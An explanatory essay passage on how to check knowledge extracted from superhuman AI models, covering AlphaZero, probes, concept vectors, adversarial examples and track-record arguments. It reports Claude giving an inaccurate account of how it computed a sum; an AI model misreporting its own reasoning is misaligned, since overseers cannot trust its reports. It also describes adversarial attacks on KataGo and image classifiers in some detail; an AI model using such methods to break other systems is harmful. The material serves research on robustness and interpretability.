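# How to tell whether knowledge extracted from a superhuman AI model is true

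## What does it mean to extract knowledge from a model that surpasses its examiners?

Some AI models outperform the best human experts at a specific task, such as choosing a chess move or predicting a protein's shape. Such a model is superhuman at that task, though it may be mediocre at others. Researchers want to learn from these models as well as use them. If a program plays better chess than any grandmaster, its play probably depends on something grandmasters would like to know. Extracted knowledge is a claim, concept or rule that someone has obtained from a model's outputs or internal activity and stated so that others can use it.

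Knowledge extracted from a superhuman model is hard to check. An examiner, meaning the person or group trying to confirm what a model appears to know, would normally compare the model's answers with known ones, as a teacher does when marking an exam. With a superhuman model, no known answers exist for the interesting findings. A surprising finding may be a fact about the world that people had missed. It may also be an artifact, meaning that the data, the model, the extraction method or the test produced it and it does not reflect a real feature of the world. Experts cannot tell which it is from their surprise alone, because artifacts surprise them too.

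### How a model comes to outperform people

Self-play is the cleanest case, because no human example enters it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters. (A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic; its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain.) The network takes in a board position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. A search procedure then plays out many continuations, guided by *p* and *v*, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the rules give a result *z*. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

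(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the predicted result gets further from the game's actual result. The second grows as the network's initial move probabilities get further from those produced by the search, and the last penalizes large parameters. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 world-champion chess program. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

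In other cases, the model's advantage comes from the amount of data. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than guessing when they try to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Neural networks can learn to do this when developers show them photographs labelled with each patient's sex and adjust their parameters to reduce errors. One earlier team used about 1.8 million training images, and its network reached an AUC of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network would rank the pair correctly about 97 times in 100. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) also report this AUC in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

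A program can also win by examining more possibilities than a person could. Stockfish searched 70 million chess positions a second in its match with AlphaZero, which searched 80 thousand a second and relied on its network to pick the promising ones. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), applies the same approach outside games. It searches through possible computer programs and found a new way to multiply matrices.

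How much people can learn from a superhuman model depends on where its ability comes from. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three sources: raw computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet have. If the ability comes from computing power, the answer may be valuable, but a person who copied the method would have to examine 70 million chess positions a second. Many systems combine these sources, including AlphaZero, so an examiner cannot assume that a brilliant move came from its network rather than its search.

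Older chess programs kept their knowledge in a form people could read. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had designed, such as king safety, pawn structure and possession of both bishops, each multiplied by a weight. Anyone could look up what a bishop pair was worth. AlphaZero has no entry for bishop pairs, only parameters to which nobody assigned a meaning. Language models' strategies also "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers can record a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input, but on their own these are no easier to read than the parameters.

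### Five routes of extraction

The simplest way to extract knowledge from a model is to run it and keep its answers. Hassabis and colleagues used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science, and put them in an open database. A biologist can use each prediction, and check it in a laboratory, without knowing how the model reached it. But the database contains no rule for how proteins fold. According to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), AlphaFold's discoveries have not turned into new human intuitions, whereas those of the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero have.

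Researchers can also look for knowledge in the network's activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict one property from them. To build one for chess, researchers might label a few thousand positions by whether White's king is safe, record the network's activations on each, and fit a simple classifier from activations to labels. If the classifier does well on positions it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the information. A concept vector is a direction in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. They score an input by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the vector and adding up the results. With three activations and the vector (0, 1, −1), the score is the second activation minus the third. This works only if the network represents concepts along straight lines, which Schut and colleagues call a strong assumption with a surprising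 amount of evidence behind it. Somebody also usually has to choose the concept beforehand. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that probes require labels and that the standard way of building concept vectors requires a concept defined by the user. Such methods therefore mostly find concepts that their users could already name. Schut and colleagues avoided choosing concepts beforehand in AlphaZero by deriving vectors from the lines of play that the program preferred.

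Researchers can also look for the part of an input that drives a prediction. Methods such as SHAP and GradCAM score each pixel or measurement by its contribution, and the scores are usually displayed as a heat map. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, calls the result the "machine view" and proposes that scientists compare it with their own. In one of Mengaldo's examples, a network diagnosed a heart conduction disorder from an electrocardiogram, and the map highlighted a broad, delayed wave that cardiologists already treat as the hallmark of the disorder. Because the two views agreed, the comparison added nothing new to knowledge of the heart. A mismatch would have given the cardiologists a hypothesis to test. But a heat map shows where the network was sensitive without showing what it detected there. It might highlight the optic disc, where the optic nerve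 leaves the eye, but not show whether colour, shape or size mattered. Yamashita and colleagues note that heat maps have not revealed which features let networks identify a person's sex from retinal photographs.

A more ambitious aim is to replace the unreadable model with a short formula that gives nearly the same answers. One technique for this is symbolic regression, in which a computer tries combinations of variables and operations and keeps the short equations that fit. *Explainable AI* (2026) notes that such methods have distilled empirical laws from data, and suggests that the representations inside large models might yield new principles too. To show what a model does, the formula has to be fitted to the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Yamashita and colleagues instead fitted a regression to patients' recorded sex, using 42 measurements from each retinal photograph. It told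 men from women with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40, and the result is readable: women had more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener tint around the disc. But the regression describes eyes, and a network may rely on something else entirely.

Finally, people can ask a language model to explain what it knows. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a conversation in which the model tutors the user, working out what the user already understands and introducing an unfamiliar idea in steps. They acknowledge that this depends on a cooperative model, and that knowledge beyond the user's own is hard to validate directly.

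Even a cooperative model may give a wrong account of itself. When Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59, it found that one path of computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. Some researchers have argued that language models can report on their own internal states, because models could learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. But in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well. When they built labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models were barely more accurate than always guessing the more common label. So a model may be inferring its report about itself from the question, much as an outsider would.

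Some newer tools read a model's activations and describe them in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in English and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate rebuild means the description must have carried more of the activation's information. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals, yet the descriptions still contained falsehoods. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king whom the text never names. The researchers could catch such errors because they had the text to check against.

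### What machines know and what people know

In a talk reported by AIhub (2022), the computer scientist Been Kim pictured the examiner's position as two overlapping circles. H holds what humans can represent, and M holds what machines can. Schut and colleagues use the same picture and write M ∩ H for what both can represent, H − M for what only humans can, and M − H for what only machines can.

Where a model's knowledge overlaps with human knowledge, checking it is easy. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently discovered the twelve openings most common in human play. They could recognise each one because more than 100,000 human games in a database began with it.

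The standard example from M − H is move 37, which AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. People who judge a finding from M − H by what they already know can be expected to think it is wrong, whether or not it is. AlphaGo went on to win, and about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it was needed. But winning a whole game is only weak evidence that any one move was good. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, says that Go players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect but do not know how to generalise it. Kim adds that in many fields it is unclear who should be learning from the machine, since even good doctors disagree with one another. Chess is easier for examiners because games have clear wins and losses and players have public ratings.

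A finding can lie outside H and still be partly checkable. Nobody can see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, but the patient's file shows whether the network answered correctly. The file supplies ground truth, the correct answer established without relying on the model under examination. It does not confirm what pattern in the retina led the network to its answer.

The diagram does not separate a model's insights from its errors. Schut and colleagues say they use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, which is harmless when the question is whether a grandmaster can learn something from a machine, but less harmless when the question is whether what the machine has learned is true. A network represents its errors in the same way as its insights, as patterns in numbers. M − H therefore contains undiscovered facts together with every spurious regularity that the network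 picked up and people did not.

Some of M − H might also stay there however good the teaching. Pierucci and colleagues draw a newer version in which the human-interpretable region sits wholly inside a larger space of distinctions that the model makes. They argue mathematically that the possible distinctions outnumber all finite descriptions, so people could not put every one into words. They say it is an empirical question whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones. They also usefully separate controlling such a pattern from explaining it. Researchers might locate the pattern, switch it on and off and measure the effects without being able to say what it means.

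### Four claims that need four tests

"The model has discovered X" runs together several claims, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for all.

1. *Present.* The model's activations carry X. A probe can test this.
2. *Used.* The model's outputs depend on X. Researchers test this by removing or altering the relevant activity and watching whether the outputs change.
3. *True.* The world is as X says. Only evidence about the world can test this: a measurement, an experiment, a proof.
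4. *New.* People did not already know X. The test is a search of the literature and a round of questions to experts.

A concept can be present in a model, used by it and new to experts, while the claim people draw from it is false. Suppose a network forecasts apple harvests from satellite photographs better than any agronomist. Researchers find a concept vector that scores high on orchards with reddish soil, and they announce that reddish soil lowers yields. A probe can read soil colour from the network's activations on new photographs, so the concept is present. Subtracting the vector makes the forecasts worse, so the network uses it. No agronomist has heard of the effect, so it is new. Then someone inspects two hundred orchards and finds that soil colour has nothing to do with yield. The region with the poorest harvests had been photographed by an ageing satellite that tinted its pictures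 red. The claim about soil is false, even though the forecasts were accurate.

Claude's account of its addition fails in a different way. Claude said it carried the one, which is a correct and centuries-old method, but it did not use that method to get 95.

The gap between *used* and *true* is the easiest to overlook, because experiments can show so convincingly that a model uses a concept. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) explain the gap in *From Observation to Insight*: "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world." A concept vector can't be true or false until somebody turns it into a statement that evidence could contradict, such as "reddish soil lowers yields" or "in positions like these, moving the queen back keeps the advantage".

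### Where an artifact can enter

- Data: the collected cases may share a regularity that holds nowhere else, and Mengaldo warns that such spurious correlations can send scientists after the wrong explanation.
- Training: the network may settle on a shortcut that earns a good score without tracking what the score was supposed to measure.
- Extraction method: the tool may add structure of its own, a possibility that Anthropic concedes for the tools with which it traces Claude's computations.
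- Measuring instrument: the camera, assay or questionnaire behind the evidence may err consistently in one direction, so that the finding describes the instrument.
- Selection among many candidates: anyone who screens hundreds of patterns and keeps the most striking will keep some that chance produced, a risk that Yamashita and colleagues name for their own subgroup comparisons.
- Human interpretation: people may attach the wrong name to a real pattern, because a handful of examples seemed to fit it.

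Which test can expose an artifact depends on where the artifact came from. If a false regularity came from the data or from training, it is in the model and may drive its outputs. Probing or altering the activations will then confirm it, and more careful probing will confirm it more firmly, so the examiner needs evidence from outside the model and its training set. If the extraction tool created the pattern, a second tool that works differently may fail to find it. Chance findings tend to disappear in fresh data. A wrong name for a pattern is harder to detect because the pattern itself keeps appearing, and the error shows only when someone looks for cases where the name applies but the pattern is absent.

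## Does superhuman performance show that what the model has learned is true?

The quickest way to vouch for a model's knowledge is to point to its results. AlphaZero outplayed a world-champion chess program, so what it has learned about chess must be right. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The model succeeds at its task far more often than luck would allow.
2. Nothing succeeds that often without accurate knowledge of the task's subject.
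3. So the concepts behind the model's success are accurate.

We can establish superhuman performance by counting successes, but any count covers only particular opponents, photographs or proteins. The conclusion that what the model has learned is true has no such limits. Even if success requires knowledge, a model that performs well on photographs of eyes might have learned about the camera rather than the eye. The success of the whole model also doesn't show that each thing it has learned is true. A doctor can have excellent results and one false belief about the liver, and the results won't reveal that belief if it rarely affects a treatment.

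### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

Image classifiers gave researchers an early reason to doubt that a model needs knowledge people would recognise in order to succeed. A classifier may label new photographs very accurately and still fail when someone alters a photograph imperceptibly. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. At first, many thought that the network had fitted random noise in its training pictures and that attackers were exploiting this defect.

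Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the right label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if, on average over the data (E),

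E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

In other words, f tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. A useful feature is also robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ, from a permitted set of small changes, to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust. The shape of an ear is probably robust, since faint changes to the pixels won't remove it. A faint texture spread over the whole picture might predict "dog" just as well, but a faint change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network only for using useful features, so it doesn't favor robust features over equally useful non-robust ones.

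To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For each photograph, they picked a target class, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog could now have the label "cat", with only the invisible alteration connecting it to cats. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

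The new network did far better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original labels. On a version of ImageNet, a larger set, it reached 87.9% against 96.6%. In a harder variant, the targets followed a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that relied on visible shapes would then do worse than chance, because it would call real dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet.

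The researchers also built a training set that kept mainly the robust features. Networks trained on it resisted attacks much better but, as Buckner notes, were less accurate on ordinary photographs. So some of the accuracy of ordinary classifiers had come from patterns that people cannot see.

The classifier that guided the alterations had itself learned from correct labels. Eric Wallace, in a commentary that Buckner discusses, therefore objected that the altered pictures had merely leaked that classifier's knowledge to the new network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but denied that it weakened their argument, since only non-robust features could have leaked. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, but they also acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, so the older explanation still accounts for some of them.

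The dispute has continued. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter standard. If non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise from how networks pack many features into a limited number of neurons. Neither proposal supports the argument that high performance shows a network has learned something true. That argument requires high accuracy to depend on the features people have in mind when they say a network knows what a dog looks like, but the mislabelled photographs show that a network can classify many images correctly without them.

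### Artifacts that carry real information

A pattern that predicts well but that nobody can see could be a discovery, a fluke or, Buckner argues, an artifact, which is a systematic and repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener who has never heard of the Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn changed its note. Yet the drop carries accurate information about the train's speed, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts to estimate how fast a signal's source is approaching.

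Buckner's other example comes from cycling in Germany. One forest reliably brought on a visual migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of view, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. Buckner had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, even though the forest contained no jagged shapes.

If artifacts can predict this well, an examiner needs a way to decide whether to use or discard one, and that decision depends partly on the purpose. A Fourier series, for instance, approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows correctly where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner points out that this may help someone who wants the rhythm of a heartbeat from an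 electrocardiogram, but could cause serious mistakes for someone who needs its voltage to set a pacemaker.

Researchers also need to know where the pattern comes from. Early image generators, for example, produced faint checkerboards. Engineers traced these to one network setting interacting with the data, and could then reduce them. When nobody knows the origin, researchers can train differently built models on the same data and see whether the pattern recurs, much as sociologists study one question with several imperfect survey methods. But Buckner concedes that researchers who don't know which design choices create which artifacts won't know what to vary. Sharing the same data also limits the test. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs learn similar non-robust features from the same pictures. A pattern that recurs across such networks isn't peculiar to one of them,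 but it could still come from the camera that took the pictures.

Buckner also proposes testing a pattern by intervening on it. The aura fails this test, because a pill that stops it changes nothing in the forest. If a network predicts protein folding from an inscrutable pattern in the amino-acid chain, and chemists can produce the folds they want by manipulating that pattern, the pattern is probably not just an artifact. This is the most convincing of the proposals because it requires an effect in the world, not just another prediction. Buckner concedes that it may be too strict for some sciences, where researchers cannot intervene.

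None of this justifies rejecting a pattern because people can't perceive it. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, and they may see strong, real contrasts in a bird's plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

Go is a better test of the argument than photographs, because nobody disputes the programs' success. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, relies on self-play and search much as AlphaZero does. Researchers measure its search in visits, roughly the number of possible continuations it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players.

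The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, used KataGo's own network to predict the replies, and learned only from its own moves. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers closed that loophole with a simple rule and trained again, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

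The new attacker exploits a mistake KataGo makes about capture. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first leads KataGo to build a large chain of stones that forms a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then works towards capturing the whole ring, and KataGo fails to save it and loses the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer prevent it.

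This worked in 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, with the rule against early passing in place. Even when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

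*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a possible explanation from KataGo's developer. The network may judge from local patterns whether a group is safe, using a method that stops working for larger groups. If so, "this group is safe" is the sort of concept that an examiner might extract from KataGo. It would be present in the activations, KataGo would use it, and it would be right in nearly every game that people play but badly wrong for rings. Wang and colleagues found some traces of the problem inside the network. They compared two positions that differed only by a single stone that broke the ring, and saw the activations diverge sharply in a few places at one layer.

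Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Those years of play tested KataGo only against opponents who were trying to play well. They are still good evidence about ordinary positions, so a professional who consults KataGo about an ordinary opening has little reason to worry.

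KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which gradually combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

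| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
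| KataGo May 2024, newer attacks added to training | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The gift attack exploited a new kind of mistake. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring, and people find all of them about equally easy to answer. In sample games on the web page *Iterated adversarial training*, one attacker gets KataGo to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them. These shapes are often efficient in normal games because they connect strongly, but here they become part of the ring that the attacker captures.

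The defences gave some protection, and more search added to it. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% at 65,536 visits. Another attacker beat the network from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes few resources, but withstanding a known attack is weak evidence that a network will withstand a new one. Because the vision transformer also failed, they suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

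Later work gives no sign that the problem has gone away. Shih and Wu (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, still cite the attacks on KataGo as evidence of imperfections in programs trained this way. The solvers they study produce a tree of moves that answers the opponent's replies, which proves whether a group can survive. Such a proof holds against any opponent, but only for the problem solved. Outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) examined which settings make an attack strongest against each of several defences. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Testing a new system only with the attacks that broke the last one may therefore miss that it is just as fragile.

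### A chess network on an unfamiliar board

Wang and colleagues needed a purpose-built opponent to expose KataGo's mistake, but a much simpler change was enough to weaken a strong chess player. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose chess moves without any search. It plays at about 2750 Elo, the level of a strong grandmaster and so not quite superhuman. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that its play falls towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order. The rules for moving pieces hardly change, and controlling the centre is still a good idea, but having seen the usual openings no longer helps.

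Lomasov and colleagues tested whether probes and concept vectors fitted to the network's activations on standard chess positions also worked on Chess960 positions. They chose six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The standard positions came from an existing collection that experts had labelled by concept. For Chess960, they had strong players label 240 new positions, 40 for each concept.

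Accuracy fell for every concept. With concept vectors, recognition of knight outposts dropped from 83.6% to 72.4%, and recognition of centre control from 77.2% to 72.9%. Lomasov and colleagues describe an overall fall of 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their figures show smaller falls, of about 1 to 12 percentage points across the three methods they tried. Accuracy was also lower in deeper layers, typically 50–65%, against 70–85% in early layers. This is hard to interpret, because early layers are close to the raw board and a probe there may simply be reading the position.

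The collapse in play shows that an impressive rating can depend on the starting position, even when the rating is quoted without mentioning it. The evidence about concepts is weaker, because a vector fitted to standard positions may have captured things that accompany knight outposts in standard games rather than the outposts themselves. In that case the vector failed, and the network's concept may be intact. Fitting new vectors to Chess960 alone gave even lower accuracy for several concepts, but 240 positions is little data to fit them on. The experiment does show that a concept vector that works on standard positions may work less well on others. Schut and colleagues used only standard positions in their study of AlphaZero's concepts, so their study doesn't show whether this is true of AlphaZero.

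### The case for trusting a track record

Scientists rely on many processes that they can't follow in detail, and it would be odd if this were never justified. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend such reliance for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. On their account, a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast, because large simulations run through far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime.

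Their answer is computational reliabilism. It descends from a general view in the theory of knowledge, reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People needn't see inside the process, but they do need grounds for thinking it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program computes what it should and that its results match the world
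- robustness analysis, which looks at whether a result survives changes to the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge.

They suggest that the approach could extend to other uses of computers if suitable grounds are available. Some of those grounds are missing for a superhuman model. A climate simulation implements equations that physicists wrote down and understand, so they can verify the code against the equations. Nobody wrote down what KataGo's network is supposed to compute to get from the board to the forecast. Experts can judge its ordinary moves, but they are least able to judge findings that go beyond their own knowledge. Trust in the model therefore has to rest mostly on validation, robustness and its history, which was excellent in KataGo's case.

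Reliabilism has a long-standing difficulty called the generality problem. Any single judgement belongs to many processes at once, and some may be more reliable than others. When KataGo evaluates a Go position that contains a large ring, the process can be described as "KataGo evaluates a Go position", which is very reliable, or as "KataGo evaluates a position that contains a large ring", which is unreliable. Before 2022 nobody knew that the narrower description mattered. So even if reliability justifies belief, a defender of track records may not know whether a given new finding comes from a reliable process.

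### Using an opaque model to find hypotheses

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, holds that accuracy on test cases gives inductive support for a network's outputs, but usually less than scientific disciplines demand of a finding. In Duede's view, no one has established another reason to trust the outputs that doesn't depend on understanding the network. But scientists can often do without such a reason. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they show that it holds. A hypothesis can even come from a dream. If a network's output only suggests where to look, its opacity does no harm, because scientists will justify the hypothesis by other means.

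Duede's first case is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic number, its signature σ. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%. So some relationship probably existed. By measuring which inputs the predictions were most sensitive to, they narrowed the geometry down to three quantities and combined these into a new one, the slope. They then conjectured a formula, and it was wrong. The network's accuracy had not revealed this. They found out by constructing unusual knots that broke the formula, and they revised it into a theorem. For every knot K of the hyperbolic type,

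|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where c is a constant, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space becomes. The theorem has a proof, and the proof does not mention the network. Anyone who doubts the theorem can check the proof without caring how the mathematicians got the idea.

In the other case, the best existing theory predicted the locations of aftershocks with an AUC of 0.583, barely better than guessing, while a neural network reached 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's maps of likely aftershocks with the patterns that known physical quantities would produce. Three quantities related to stress in the rock accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, though none was among its inputs or outputs. This finding alone describes only the network's predictions, but Duede argues that the theory improved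 with these quantities meets the usual standards of geophysics because it fits basic physics, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did.

This is mostly good news for extracted knowledge, because an examiner can learn something from KataGo or a chemistry model without first settling whether it is trustworthy in general. A good track record justifies looking at a model's suggestions, and the examiner can then use a separate test to check whether each one is true. This only works if such a test exists. In Duede's view, justification is needed again where scientists treat a network's outputs as findings in their own right, as they do in protein folding.

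### The conditions over which a track record counts

A model's track record supports its outputs on new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. If it has made no mistakes on n cases drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 3/n. For 1,000 Go positions, that limit is about 0.3%. But if 0.1% of positions contain rings, the model could misjudge every one of those and still have a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on the 1,000.

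People can easily rely on a model's record outside the conditions it covers without noticing. The setting may change, as when someone shuffles the pieces or a hospital buys a new camera. Someone may also start choosing the cases, such as an attacker or a researcher who searches a model's outputs for the most surprising ones. Since errors are surprising too, the outputs the researcher selects are likely to contain a higher proportion of errors than the model's outputs in general. And a record of predicting a system that nobody interferes with is weak evidence about what will happen when somebody does, as Buckner's aura shows.

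Finally, a model's track record is evidence about its outputs, while the extracted knowledge is usually a general statement that someone has inferred from those outputs. KataGo's wins are evidence that it chooses good moves against ordinary opponents, but they are only indirect evidence for a rule such as "a large connected group is safe", which has no track record until people apply it. Confirming that rule would require testing it on large groups of many shapes, including shapes that rarely occur in good play, and against an opponent trying to make it fail.

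## Is the concept in the model, or was it made by the method that found it?

Before testing a rule such as "a large connected group is safe" on the Go board, researchers need to know whether KataGo contains it. Someone who extracts a concept from a network claims that the concept is present in the activations and, usually, that the network uses it. Experiments on the network can test both claims. But the usual evidence is a probe with high accuracy, and a probe can easily be accurate for reasons that don't support either claim.

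### How to train a probe

Training starts with examples that differ in the concept and, ideally, in nothing else. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, wanted to detect ambition in language models' activations. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two new versions of each, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. A language model then labelled every sentence again, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels differed, which left 11,854 examples.

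They fed each example to the model under study and recorded its activations *h* at one layer, which in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(concept present) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the ambitious sentences and close to 0 for the others. The weights w also define a direction in the activations, so a trained linear probe gives a concept vector. A more flexible probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

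High accuracy on new sentences may mean only that the probe learned the task from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. The examples may also differ in something besides the concept. In the pair about followers, only the ambitious sentence contains a number. If many pairs differed in this way, a probe for numbers would pass as a probe for ambition.

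### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang check the first possibility by giving the probe a task whose answers are random. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. No knowledge of grammar helps with this. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They then calculated

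selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

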